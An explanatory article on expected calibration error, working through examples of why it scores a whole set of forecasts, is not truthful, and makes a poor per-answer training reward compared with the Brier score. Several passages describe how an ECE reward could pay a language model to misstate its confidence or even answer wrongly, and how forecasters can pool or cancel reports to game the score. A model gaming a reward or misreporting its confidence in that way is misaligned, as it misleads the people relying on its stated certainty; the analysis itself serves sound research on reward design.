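# Why calibration error scores a set of predictions and cannot reward a single report

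## How calibration error is computed from a set of predictions

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of forecasts is from this agreement. The calculation sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of forecasts that came true, and averages the differences. Because ECE describes a set of forecasts, it is hard to use for training a model, since training rewards answers one at a time.

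*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calls ECE perhaps the most widely used measure of miscalibration. It is more common in research papers than in product releases. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration figure in the public documents for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

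### Reports and outcomes

A report is a stated probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a language model, the report is usually its confidence that its own answer is correct, and an answer key or an automatic checker supplies the outcome.

An evaluator can get a confidence report from a language model by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, or small pieces of text, in its answer. An evaluator can also sample many answers to the same question and measure how often they agree, but the simplest way is to ask the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requests a multiple-choice answer and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 is the right number for a blind guess among four options. The benchmark counts a response with no usable number as a random answer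 with 25% confidence, because dropping these responses would make any model that refuses the hard questions look better than it is.

These methods can disagree about the same model. What a confidence estimates also depends on when the model is asked for it. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) prompts for one confidence before the working and another after the answer. The first estimates how often the model would solve the question over many attempts, and the second estimates how likely the answer it gave is to be right.

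Reports are calibrated if, among all reports of a given value, the share that come true equals that value. In the standard example, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), 80 of 100 predictions at 0.8 should be correct. This definition doesn't apply to a single answer, since one answer at 0.8 is compatible with calibration whether it turns out right or wrong. Calibrated reports also may not show which answers are wrong. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, but its reports don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

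### The formula, on eight reports

To compute ECE, divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, commonly ten or fifteen of equal width, and put each report into its bin. With N reports in all and n of them in a given bin,

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × | mean report in the bin − mean outcome in the bin |

Suppose a model answers eight questions. It reports 0.8 on four of them and gets three right. It reports 0.6 on the other four and gets one right. With ten bins of equal width, the two values fall into different ones.

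| Report | Answers | Correct | Mean outcome | Gap | Bin surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 3.2 − 3 = 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 |

Each bin holds half the reports, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.20.

ECE can also be computed from the last column, the bin surplus, which is the sum of the reports in a bin minus the sum of their outcomes. A positive surplus means overconfidence. Adding up the sizes of the surpluses, ignoring their signs, and dividing by the number of reports again gives (0.2 + 1.4) / 8 = 0.20. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel only when they fall in the same bin. Both surpluses here are positive, so merging the two bins would not change the ECE. But if all four answers at 0.8 had been correct, the surplus there would be −0.8, and the ECE with separate bins would be (0.8 + 1.4) / 8 = 0.275. With only two bins,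 split at 0.5, all eight reports would share one bin, and the ECE of the same answers would drop to 0.6 / 8 = 0.075.

### The Brier score

The Brier score of one report is the squared difference between the report and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A report of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong, while a report of 0.6 scores 0.16 if correct and 0.36 if wrong. For the eight answers, the total is 3 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.00, and the average is 0.25.

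So the Brier score of a set is the mean of its members' scores, which *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists among the basic facts about it. Each of the eight scores depends on one report and one outcome, and would stay the same if the other seven answers were removed. ECE averages the reports and the outcomes within each bin first, then takes the absolute difference between the two averages. Taking the absolute difference for each answer first and then averaging would give 0.45 instead of 0.20. The 0.20 can't be split into eight separate scores, because what any one report adds to it depends on the others in its bin.

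The Brier score has a second property that ECE does not share. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to one report and its outcome. It is proper if a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than report their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The proof that he found one takes two lines. If the true belief is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is

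q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when p = q. Someone who believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0.8 instead raises it to 0.28.

The leftover term, q(1 − q), is the minimum that *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, gives for its Brier score. It measures how uncertain the question is, and honest reporting cannot remove it. A model that guesses blindly among four options and honestly reports 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, although its reports are perfectly calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this figure as their baseline. Of the 15 models they tested, five scored worse than the baseline, and the best two scored 0.103. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) do not count squared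 error as a measure of calibration because this term can keep a calibrated forecaster's error from shrinking towards zero, however many forecasts it makes.

### The population value and its estimate

The 0.20 above describes eight answers. Usually the interesting question is how the model will do on the next thousand, and that is a different quantity:

population ECE = expected value of | P(outcome = 1 given the report) − report |

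Here P is the true frequency of correct answers at a given report value, over all questions of the relevant kind, which nobody observes. The binned formula uses a finite sample to estimate the calibration error defined by P. Both the true error and the estimate are called ECE, which continues to cause confusion. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, suggest reading the E as "Estimated" when the number comes from data. Hartline and colleagues credit ECE to Foster and Vohra in 1997, while Guo and colleagues credit the binned version to Naeini and colleagues in 2015.

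Binning lowers the estimate because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. This would happen even with unlimited data, so it helps to consider a third quantity, the binned error of the whole population, which *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes out next to the figure for a dataset. Chance raises the estimate because the number of correct answers in a bin fluctuates around its expected value, and the absolute value turns a fluctuation in either direction into a positive gap.

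The upward bias is large for small sets. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so its answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time and its answers at 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Its population ECE is zero. With four questions at each confidence level, as in the example, the binomial distribution gives expected gaps of 0.164 at 0.8 and 0.207 at 0.6, for an expected ECE of about 0.19. The 0.20 in the worked example is therefore almost no evidence of miscalibration. The gap at 0.8 cannot even fall below 0.05, because the fraction correct among four answers must be a multiple of a quarter. With four hundred questions at each level, the same model's expected ECE would be about 0.02, and a measured 0.20 would be strong evidence of miscalibration.

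Roelofs and colleagues found the same effect at a more realistic size. They simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, using 200 examples and 15 bins, and the binned estimate systematically showed large calibration errors. They also found that adding bins does not always help. More bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer answers in each bin, and the best number of bins depends on the sample size.

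A better estimator cannot avoid the problem in general. Chatterjee and Barber, who propose an alternative to binning, restate a known impossibility result for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a model's reports can take any value in some interval around c, then for every estimator and every sample size there is some population on which the estimator's expected value is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 when c is one half.

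If no exact report appears twice in a sample, two populations with different calibration errors can produce data that look the same. In the first, each answer with a report near c is right with probability c, independently of the rest. In the second, answers with the same exact report are either all right or all wrong, and the two kinds of report are finely mixed so that a share c of them are right. The squared calibration error is about zero in the first population and about c(1 − c) in the second, so any estimate must be off by at least half the difference for one of them.

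This result only partly applies when a model is asked for its confidence in words, because models tend to answer with a handful of round numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Most of the reports were at a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. When the possible reports are few and fixed, each can have its own bin, and the estimate converges to the population value as the data grow. Reports from token probabilities almost never repeat, so the result still applies to them.

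### Rewards, rollouts and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In each attempt, called a rollout or an episode, the model produces one complete response to a prompt. A reward function assigns that response a number, and the training step makes highly rewarded responses more likely. In much current training on mathematics and code, the reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, which can drift. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B on correctness alone. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence also grew. This drift is why there is interest in adding a reward for calibration.

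A reward means little without something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the comparison from other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of rollouts, today usually 8 or 16, and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the rollout receives this advantage. A positive value makes the response more likely and a negative value less likely. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that if all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, a reward for correctness alone gives every rollout an advantage of zero, so the group contributes nothing to training.

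One of the confidence rewards that Wang and colleagues study is correctness minus the Brier score. In a group of four rollouts that are right at 0.8, right at 0.6, wrong at 0.8 and wrong at 0.6, the rewards are 0.96, 0.84, −0.64 and −0.36. Their mean is 0.20 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly 1.07, 0.90, −1.19 and −0.79. The more confident report is reinforced more when the answer is right and penalised more when it is wrong. If all four rollouts had reported 0.8, the advantages would have been 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as with a reward for correctness alone. GRPO can favour one report over another only if both appear in the sample, so the habit of repeating a few high values is a problem for training as well.

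Some trainers leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division gives too much weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, because their rewards vary little. Finlay and colleagues also train without it. Either way, the calculation starts from one reward per rollout, whereas the ECE of 0.20 is a single figure for all eight answers.

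## What one report earns under calibration error

A reward for single answers has to assign a value to each one. A simple way to test whether a score can do this is to change one report, hold the other reports and all outcomes fixed, and see how the score changes. A correct answer reported at 0.8 adds 0.04 to the total Brier score regardless of the other reports, but it can raise the ECE of one set of predictions and lower the ECE of another.

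### One report in one bin

It is easier to work with N × ECE, the total error, than with ECE itself. Multiplying a bin's gap by the number of reports in it gives the size of the bin surplus, so, as with the eight answers earlier,

N × ECE = sum over bins of | bin surplus |

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for binned ECE, with expected values in place of sums. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity with one bin for each exact report value. The latter paper subtracts reports from outcomes, so a positive number there means underconfidence.

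Suppose a report r has outcome y, and let S be the surplus of the other reports in its bin. The report adds r − y to the surplus, which changes the bin's contribution from |S| to |S + r − y|. A report that equals its outcome, 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, adds nothing to any bin's surplus. Replacing such a report with r keeps N the same and changes the total error by |S + r − y| − |S|.

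Suppose the bin holds ten other reports of 0.8, which sum to 8. The surplus S, this sum minus the number of correct answers, is +1.0 if seven answers are correct and −1.0 if nine are. An eleventh answer, also reported at 0.8, is correct and adds −0.2 to S. In the first case, S goes from 1.0 to 0.8 and the total error falls by 0.2. In the second, S goes from −1.0 to −1.2 and the total error rises by 0.2. In a set of 100 answers, these are changes of 0.002 in ECE. A trainer who rewarded each answer for the error it removed would reward the eleventh answer in the first case and penalise it equally in the second.

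The table adds the case where the eleventh answer is wrong.

| | Correct, reported at 0.8 | Wrong, reported at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total error if S = +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Change in total error if S = −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Addition to total Brier score, for any S | +0.04 | +0.64 |

The middle row is the most worrying for a trainer. When the other reports are underconfident, a confident wrong answer lowers the total error by 0.8, while a confident right answer raises it. A weather forecaster can't make it rain, but a language model has some control over whether its answer is correct, and here it would earn more reward for a wrong one.

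### The best report for a given surplus

Suppose the reporter assigns probability q to the answer being correct. If S is 1 or more, S + r − y cannot be negative, because r − y is never below −1. The absolute value then has no effect, so the total error changes by r − y, which has an expected value of r − q. If S is −1 or less, the total error changes by y − r, which has an expected value of q − r.

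An honest report has an expected change of zero in both cases. Any lower report in the same bin reduces the expected error when the surplus is above 1, and any higher one reduces it when the surplus is below −1. The belief q doesn't affect which report is best, because it shifts the expected change by the same amount for every report in the bin. In an overconfident bin running from 0.7 to 0.8, reporters who believe 0.72 and 0.78 both minimize their expected error by reporting 0.70.

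For a surplus between −1 and 1, the belief matters a little. The expected contribution of the bin is

q × | r − (1 − S) | + (1 − q) × | r − (−S) |

which is a weighted distance from r to two points, 1 − S and −S. The minimum is at the point with the larger weight. So the best report is 1 − S if q is above one half and −S if q is below it, or the nearest value that the bin allows. Suppose for simplicity that one bin covers the whole range and S is 0.3. A reporter who believes 0.6 does best by reporting 0.7, and so does a reporter who believes 0.95. If S is zero, as for a report alone in its bin, the contribution is the absolute error |r − y|, and the best report is 1 or 0.

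*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives a formula for ECE that shows why a report's contribution depends on the other reports. Each report value r gets a weight between −1 and 1, and ECE is the largest average of weight times y − r that any choice of weights can produce. The best weights are +1 where the reports are too low and −1 where they are too high, so they depend on the whole set. Fixing the weights would give each report its own separate term, but that term would be a straight line in r, and the reporter would always gain by moving r further in one direction.

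Someone who forecasts every day can see the surplus so far and adjust for it. Foster and Hart (2021) use this idea in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* to build procedures that choose each forecast so that its error tends to go in the opposite direction from past errors. These procedures essentially keep the calibration score from growing, whatever the weather. Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name, since the method doesn't actually predict rain.

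A language model usually can't see the other reports in its batch, but they still affect its reward, because the trainer computes the reward afterwards, when the surplus exists. If the model is overconfident in most batches, lower reports will earn more in most batches, and its confidence will come down, as it should for the set as a whole. But if two reports are in the same bin, the pressure to lower them is equally strong even when one answer has a 90% chance of being right and the other has a 50% chance. This can correct the average level of confidence, but it gives the model no reason to distinguish between the two answers.

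### Moving to another bin

Changing a report can also move it to another bin. Let A be the surplus of the other reports in the old bin and B the surplus of the reports already in the new one. When the report changes from r to r′, the total for the two bins goes from |A + r − y| + |B| to |A| + |B + r′ − y|.

Suppose the bins meet at 0.8, with A = +1 below the edge and B = −1 above it. If the answer is correct, raising the report from 0.799 to 0.801 increases the total error from 1.799 to 2.199. If the answer is wrong, the same change reduces the total error from 2.799 to 1.199.

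The best report can be in a bin far from the reporter's belief. Suppose a model gave 30 other answers a confidence of 0.05 and all 30 were wrong, leaving a surplus of 1.5 in the lowest bin. A reporter who believes another answer has a 0.79 chance of being right does best to report 0. This puts a probable success in the lowest bin and changes its surplus by an expected 0 − 0.79 = −0.79. Even if the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 were heavily underconfident, a report just under 0.9 would reduce the error by only about 0.11 in expectation.

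ECE can also jump without binning because, as Foster and Hart note, it treats a forecast of 69.9% separately from one of 70%. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common cases, one that never comes true and one that always does. Reporting 0.5 for both gives an ECE of zero, but reporting 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second gives 0.499. The second pair of reports is slightly more informative and has a slightly better Brier score, 0.249 instead of 0.25. With bins of equal width, an odd number of bins puts these two reports in the same bin and gives an ECE of almost zero, while an even number separates them and gives almost one half.

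These jumps can be reasonably defended when ECE is used for evaluation. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constant forecast of 0.75 for events that happen 75% of the time, then very slightly lowers the forecast for the events that will happen and raises it for the others. ECE jumps from zero to about 3/8. A decision maker who acts whenever the forecast is at least 0.75 now makes the wrong choice every time, although the new forecasts contain enough information to make the right one. The large ECE correctly reflects that taking these forecasts at face value leads to bad decisions. But when a score that jumps this way is used to reward one report, it gives a learner very little guidance about how to change that report.

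### Additive scores

A score is additive if its value for a set is the sum or average of values that each depend on only one member. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, call such scores decomposable and give squared error as an example. They class ECE as non-decomposable because it is "a global function of the predictions". The eleventh answer in the example above proves that binned ECE is not additive. If the total error were a sum of separate values, a correct answer at 0.8 would change it by the same amount in both cases, but the changes are −0.2 and +0.2.

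Whether one report raises or lowers ECE depends on the rest of the set, but not every non-additive score has this problem. Rothblum and Yona also discuss the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that a classifier wrongly marks as positive. This score isn't additive either, because the amount one mistake adds depends on how many negative cases there are. But one more false positive in a given set always raises the rate.

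Squaring the surplus instead of taking its absolute value doesn't solve the problem. Leaving the weighting by bin size aside, the change from adding one report is

(S + r − y)² − S² = 2S(r − y) + (r − y)²

The second term is the Brier score of the report. The first term depends on the other reports and can easily be larger. For the correct answer at 0.8, the change is −0.36 when S is +1 and +0.44 when S is −1. The Brier score omits the first term, so its reward for a report stays the same when the rest of the set changes.

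### Ties among calibrated policies

The effect of one report on ECE shrinks to zero as the set grows. Adding r − y to a surplus changes its size by at most 1, so one report changes ECE by at most 1/N relative to a report that equals its outcome. In the population limit, ECE can evaluate only a policy, meaning the rule that decides which report to give for each question.

ECE is a function of the joint distribution of reports and outcomes, meaning how often each report value occurs and how often answers with that value are right. The Brier score is also a function of this distribution, but it is an average of the scores for individual reports. The difference shows when two populations are combined. Suppose every report in both is 0.8, and the answers are right 100% of the time in one and 60% of the time in the other. Each has an ECE of 0.2. When they are combined in equal parts, 80% of the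 answers are right, so the ECE is zero. The Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.28, and the combined population's score is 0.16, the average of the two.

Population ECE is zero for every perfectly calibrated policy, meaning one whose reports match their conditional frequencies. According to Błasiok and colleagues, these are exactly the policies that divide the questions into groups, in any way, and report for each question the share of its group that comes true.

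Suppose a model faces three equally common kinds of question and answers them correctly with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. There are five ways to group the three kinds.

| Reports for the three kinds | Population ECE | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 (honest) | 0 | 0.153 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 | 0.195 |
| 0.55, 0.7, 0.55 | 0 | 0.235 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 |

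Honest reporting is one of five policies that tie for the best possible ECE. The fourth policy even gives less confidence to the kind of question the model answers best than to the kind it answers second best. With ten kinds of question, there are up to 115,975 calibrated policies. The Brier score gives the five policies in the table different scores, and the honest one gets the best. It can do this only because it isn't zero for every calibrated policy.

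ECE can also prefer a less informative policy. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) considers weather that alternates between rain and no rain. One forecaster always says 50%, while another says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones. The first has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. The second separates the two kinds of day perfectly but is too cautious, with an ECE of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.0625. Training the second forecaster on ECE alone would push it towards calibration, but it could get there equally well by becoming more confident or by forecasting 50% every day.

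Gopalan and Hu explain the tie by imagining a second world in which each event happens with exactly the probability reported for it. If the reports are perfectly calibrated, the joint distribution of reports and outcomes is the same in both worlds. Someone who sees only the reports and outcomes therefore can't tell whether the reports are the true probabilities or averages over larger groups. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use calibrated forecasts as if they were the true probabilities, but calibration doesn't show whether the forecaster knew more than the forecasts revealed.

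ECE therefore fails as a reward in two separate ways. It assigns no fixed value to a single report, and even across a whole population it does not score honest reports better than other calibrated ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) mentions the common criticism that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, since trivial predictors can minimise it, but that criticism concerns only the second failing.

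Under ECE, the effect of each report depends on the others, and honest reports are not favored over dishonest ones. A measure can have either failing without the other. Mean absolute error gives every report a fixed value, |r − y|, but a reporter who believes 0.6 does best by saying 1. Hartline and colleagues construct a measure from squared bin surpluses whose expected value is lowest for honest reports, though the effect of each report still depends on the others. The tie at zero ECE between honest and dishonest reports holds only in the population limit. On a finite set, dishonest reports can have a lower expected ECE than honest ones.

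## Whether honest reports give the lowest calibration error

Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every event in a fixed set. Stating those probabilities gives the lowest expected Brier score, but often not the lowest expected ECE. Hartline and colleagues, using a term from Haghtalab and colleagues, call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who states the true probabilities always gets the lowest expected error. ECE is not truthful, even on sets of only two events. A forecaster can get a lower expected ECE than honest reports would give by reporting the same probability for every event, or by using later reports to cancel the errors of earlier ones.

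### Giving every question the same report

Suppose two independent events have true probabilities of 25% and 75%. An honest forecaster reports 0.25 and 0.75, while another reports 0.5 for both. If each distinct report has its own bin, the ECE depends on the outcomes as follows.

| Outcomes | Probability | ECE of reporting 0.25 and 0.75 | ECE of reporting 0.5 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 |
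| 0, 0 | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 3/16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The forecaster who says 0.5 twice has half the honest forecaster's expected ECE and never has a higher ECE, whatever the outcomes. But the honest forecaster has the lower expected Brier score, 0.1875 against 0.25. The example comes from Hartline and colleagues, who use it to compare several other calibration measures. Under the smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with gradually changing weights, the honest forecaster again has the higher expected error, 0.234 against 0.1875.

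This kind of pooling never raises ECE on any set of reports and outcomes. The proof needs only the triangle inequality, which says that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. If the bins have surpluses S₁ to Sₖ, then

N × ECE = |S₁| + … + |Sₖ| ≥ |S₁ + … + Sₖ|

If we replace every report with the average of all the reports, they all fall in one bin. This changes neither the sum of the reports nor the outcomes, so the surplus of that bin is S₁ + … + Sₖ. The right-hand side is therefore the total error after pooling.

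The forecaster doesn't need to know any outcomes to do this, only their own reports. Hartline and colleagues prove the result for ECE, with and without wide bins, and for several smoother measures.

Pooling leaves the ECE unchanged if all the surpluses have the same sign. The eight answers at 0.8 and 0.6 from the first worked example were overconfident in both bins, so reporting 0.7 for all of them would leave the ECE at 0.20. But an honest forecaster's surpluses arise by chance, so they can have opposite signs. The perfectly calibrated model with four answers at 0.8 and four at 0.6 had an expected ECE of about 0.19. If it reported 0.7 for all eight, its expected ECE would fall to about 0.13, while its expected Brier score would worsen slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21.

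The gap can be much larger when reports don't repeat. In an example that Hartline and colleagues adapt from Qiao and Valiant (2021), the true probabilities of many questions lie at random points between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest reports are then all different, so each has its own bin. The mean outcome in each bin is 0 or 1, which differs from the report by at least 1/3. The honest forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3 however many questions there are, and its expected value is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has all reports in one bin, so the ECE is only that bin's sampling error, about 0.013 for 1,000 questions.

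Most published ECE figures use wide bins, which greatly reduce the gap between the honest forecaster and the constant 0.5. With ten equal bins and 1,000 questions, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.025, still twice that of the constant 0.5. Even a constant 0.51, which is miscalibrated, scores better than the honest forecaster, at about 0.015. With a million questions, the honest forecaster and the constant 0.5 would both score below 0.001, and the difference would be negligible. For binned ECE, then, the advantage of pooling over honest reporting matters mostly on small sets. On large sets, the more serious problem is that ECE doesn't penalise pooling.

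### What pooling throws away

The Brier score does penalise it, and a standard decomposition shows where the penalty comes from. Take a bin in which every report is exactly r and the mean outcome is m. The same algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with m in place of the true belief, gives the average Brier score in the bin as (r − m)² + m(1 − m). Averaging over bins, weighted by size,

Brier score = average of (r − m)² + average of m(1 − m)

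The first term is the calibration part, a squared relative of ECE. The second is the refinement part, which is low when the mean outcomes in the bins are close to 0 or 1. If b is the base rate, the refinement part can be split again:

average of m(1 − m) = b(1 − b) − average of (m − b)²

b(1 − b) depends only on the outcomes. The last average is the resolution, which measures how far the reports separate cases that come true from cases that don't. For the original eight answers, the calibration part is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.35² = 0.0625. The base rate is one half, so b(1 − b) is 0.25, and the resolution also happens to be 0.0625. The total is 0.0625 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.25, the Brier score found earlier.

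Pooling sets the resolution to zero. If we use true probabilities in place of observed frequencies, the honest reports in the two-event example have a calibration part of 0 and a resolution of 0.0625. Reporting 0.5 twice keeps the calibration part at 0 but lowers the resolution to 0, so the expected Brier score rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

Statisticians knew this long before anyone used ECE to evaluate neural networks. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) credit the two-part split to Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 technical report, *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describes a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day as "well-calibrated but clearly useless". It also proves that the score from any strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score, splits into a calibration part and a refinement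 part. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to events with more than two possible outcomes, and argues that both parts measure qualities we would want in a forecast even without scoring rules.

DeGroot and Fienberg also compare calibrated forecasters without using a score. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second by adding suitable random noise to the first one's forecasts. The forecaster who always gives the base rate is the least refined, and the one who always correctly says 0 or 1 is the most refined. Many pairs of forecasters between these extremes cannot be ranked this way.

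Of the five calibrated policies compared earlier, one reports 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 for the three kinds of question, and another reports 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. A user who acts only on answers with at least an 85% chance of being right can use the second policy but not the first. A user who acts at 50% is better off with the first, which correctly marks two kinds of question as worth acting on. The first policy has the better Brier score, but a different proper score could reverse the order. Foster and Hart construct a similar case in which one perfectly calibrated forecaster does at least as well as another under the Brier score but worse under a different proper score. So when neither forecaster is fully honest, the choice of proper score can change which one ranks higher.

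The split can mislead on real data. If no report appears twice, every bin holds one answer, so every m is 0 or 1, the refinement part is zero, and the calibration part equals the whole Brier score. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster would appear to have a calibration part of about 0.24, and the constant forecaster one near zero. The honest forecaster still has the better total, 0.24 against 0.25, but rewarding the calibration part alone would bring back the incentive to pool.

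### Cancelling earlier errors

Pooling works even if the forecaster gives all the reports at once. A forecaster who sees each outcome before giving the next report has another option, which Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate with a sequence of blocks of three events. The forecaster knows that the first event in each block is a fair coin flip, the second never happens, and the third always happens.

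An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1 in every block. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 for the coin flip, but then uses one of the two certain events to balance the result.

| Coin flip | Outcomes in the block | Honest reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |

In every block, the strategic forecaster reports 0.5 twice, and exactly one of those two events happens, so the surplus at 0.5 returns to zero. The remaining report is exactly right, and the ECE is therefore 0 at the end of every block.

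Over 300 steps, the honest forecaster reports 0.5 100 times. The number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about four, so the expected ECE is 4/300, or about 0.013. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 100 × 0.25 / 300, or about 0.083. The strategic forecaster reports 0.5 200 times, so its Brier score is twice as high, about 0.167. A forecaster can get a perfect ECE while reporting a 50% chance of an event they know is impossible.

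An ECE of 0.013 is small, and the honest forecaster's ECE would keep shrinking in a longer sequence. Haghtalab and colleagues prevent the gap from closing by giving every coin a slightly different bias, with probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. The honest reports for the coins no longer repeat, so each leaves an error of at least 1/4. Since a third of the steps are coin flips, the honest ECE is at least 1/12, or about 0.083, for any number of blocks. The strategic forecaster reports 0.5 for every coin, balances those reports as before, and gets an ECE of 0.

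The paper uses examples like these to measure the truthfulness gap of a range of calibration measures. A gap is a pair of penalties on the same sequence, one that some strategy can achieve and one that the honest forecaster gets. The penalties are totals over T steps, so if a penalty is proportional to T, the average error does not shrink to zero as T grows.

| Measure | Best strategy's total penalty | Honest forecaster's total penalty |
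|---|---|---|
| ECE; maximum swap regret | 0 | at least proportional to T |
| Smooth calibration error; distance from calibration; interval calibration error; Laplace-kernel calibration error | 0 | at least proportional to √T |
| U-calibration error | at most a constant | at least proportional to √T |
| Proper scoring rules | equal to the honest forecaster's | the lowest possible |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error | at least a fixed fraction of the honest forecaster's | within a constant factor of the lowest possible |

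The measures in the second row avoid the sudden jumps of ECE. Distance from calibration, for instance, is the total amount the reports would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. Maximum swap regret and U-calibration error measure how much better a forecaster could have done under the worst choice of proper scoring rule. Smoothing reduces the gap from T to √T but doesn't eliminate it. Proper scoring rules have no gap, but they penalize even calibrated forecasts, as the Brier score does. The measure in the last row is their own, one of a few that researchers have designed to be truthful or nearly so.

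Real events don't arrive in blocks with two certainties, but for smooth calibration error, at least, a strategic forecaster can beat an honest one without such blocks. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any sequence of T independent events with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, the honest forecaster has a total error of order √T, while some strategy has an error that grows only like a power of log T.

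People notice the same opportunity without any theory. In *Calibration tools & perverse incentives*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes keeping a prediction book to check his calibration. If only half of his 80% predictions have come true, he has a good reason to be more careful about what he calls 80% likely. But he is also tempted to record something he thinks is more than 90% likely as 80%, because that makes his calibration graph look right.

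Suppose a forecaster has made ten predictions at 80% and five came true. The bin's surplus, its predicted successes minus its actual successes, is 8 − 5 = 3. Each further event that he believes is 95% likely but records at 80% changes the surplus by an expected −0.15. Twenty of these would bring the expected surplus to zero, with 24 successes expected out of 30, but his original ten predictions would be just as inaccurate as before.

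Soares describes only his own experience and doesn't count how often he has done this, but his account shows that the incentive can affect someone who understands it and wants to be honest. He says he probably misses many more cases than he catches, especially when he plays a calibration game on his phone without paying much attention. He doubts that more self-control is the answer and considers looking only at the game's accuracy score.

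### Calibration as a criterion in the 1980s

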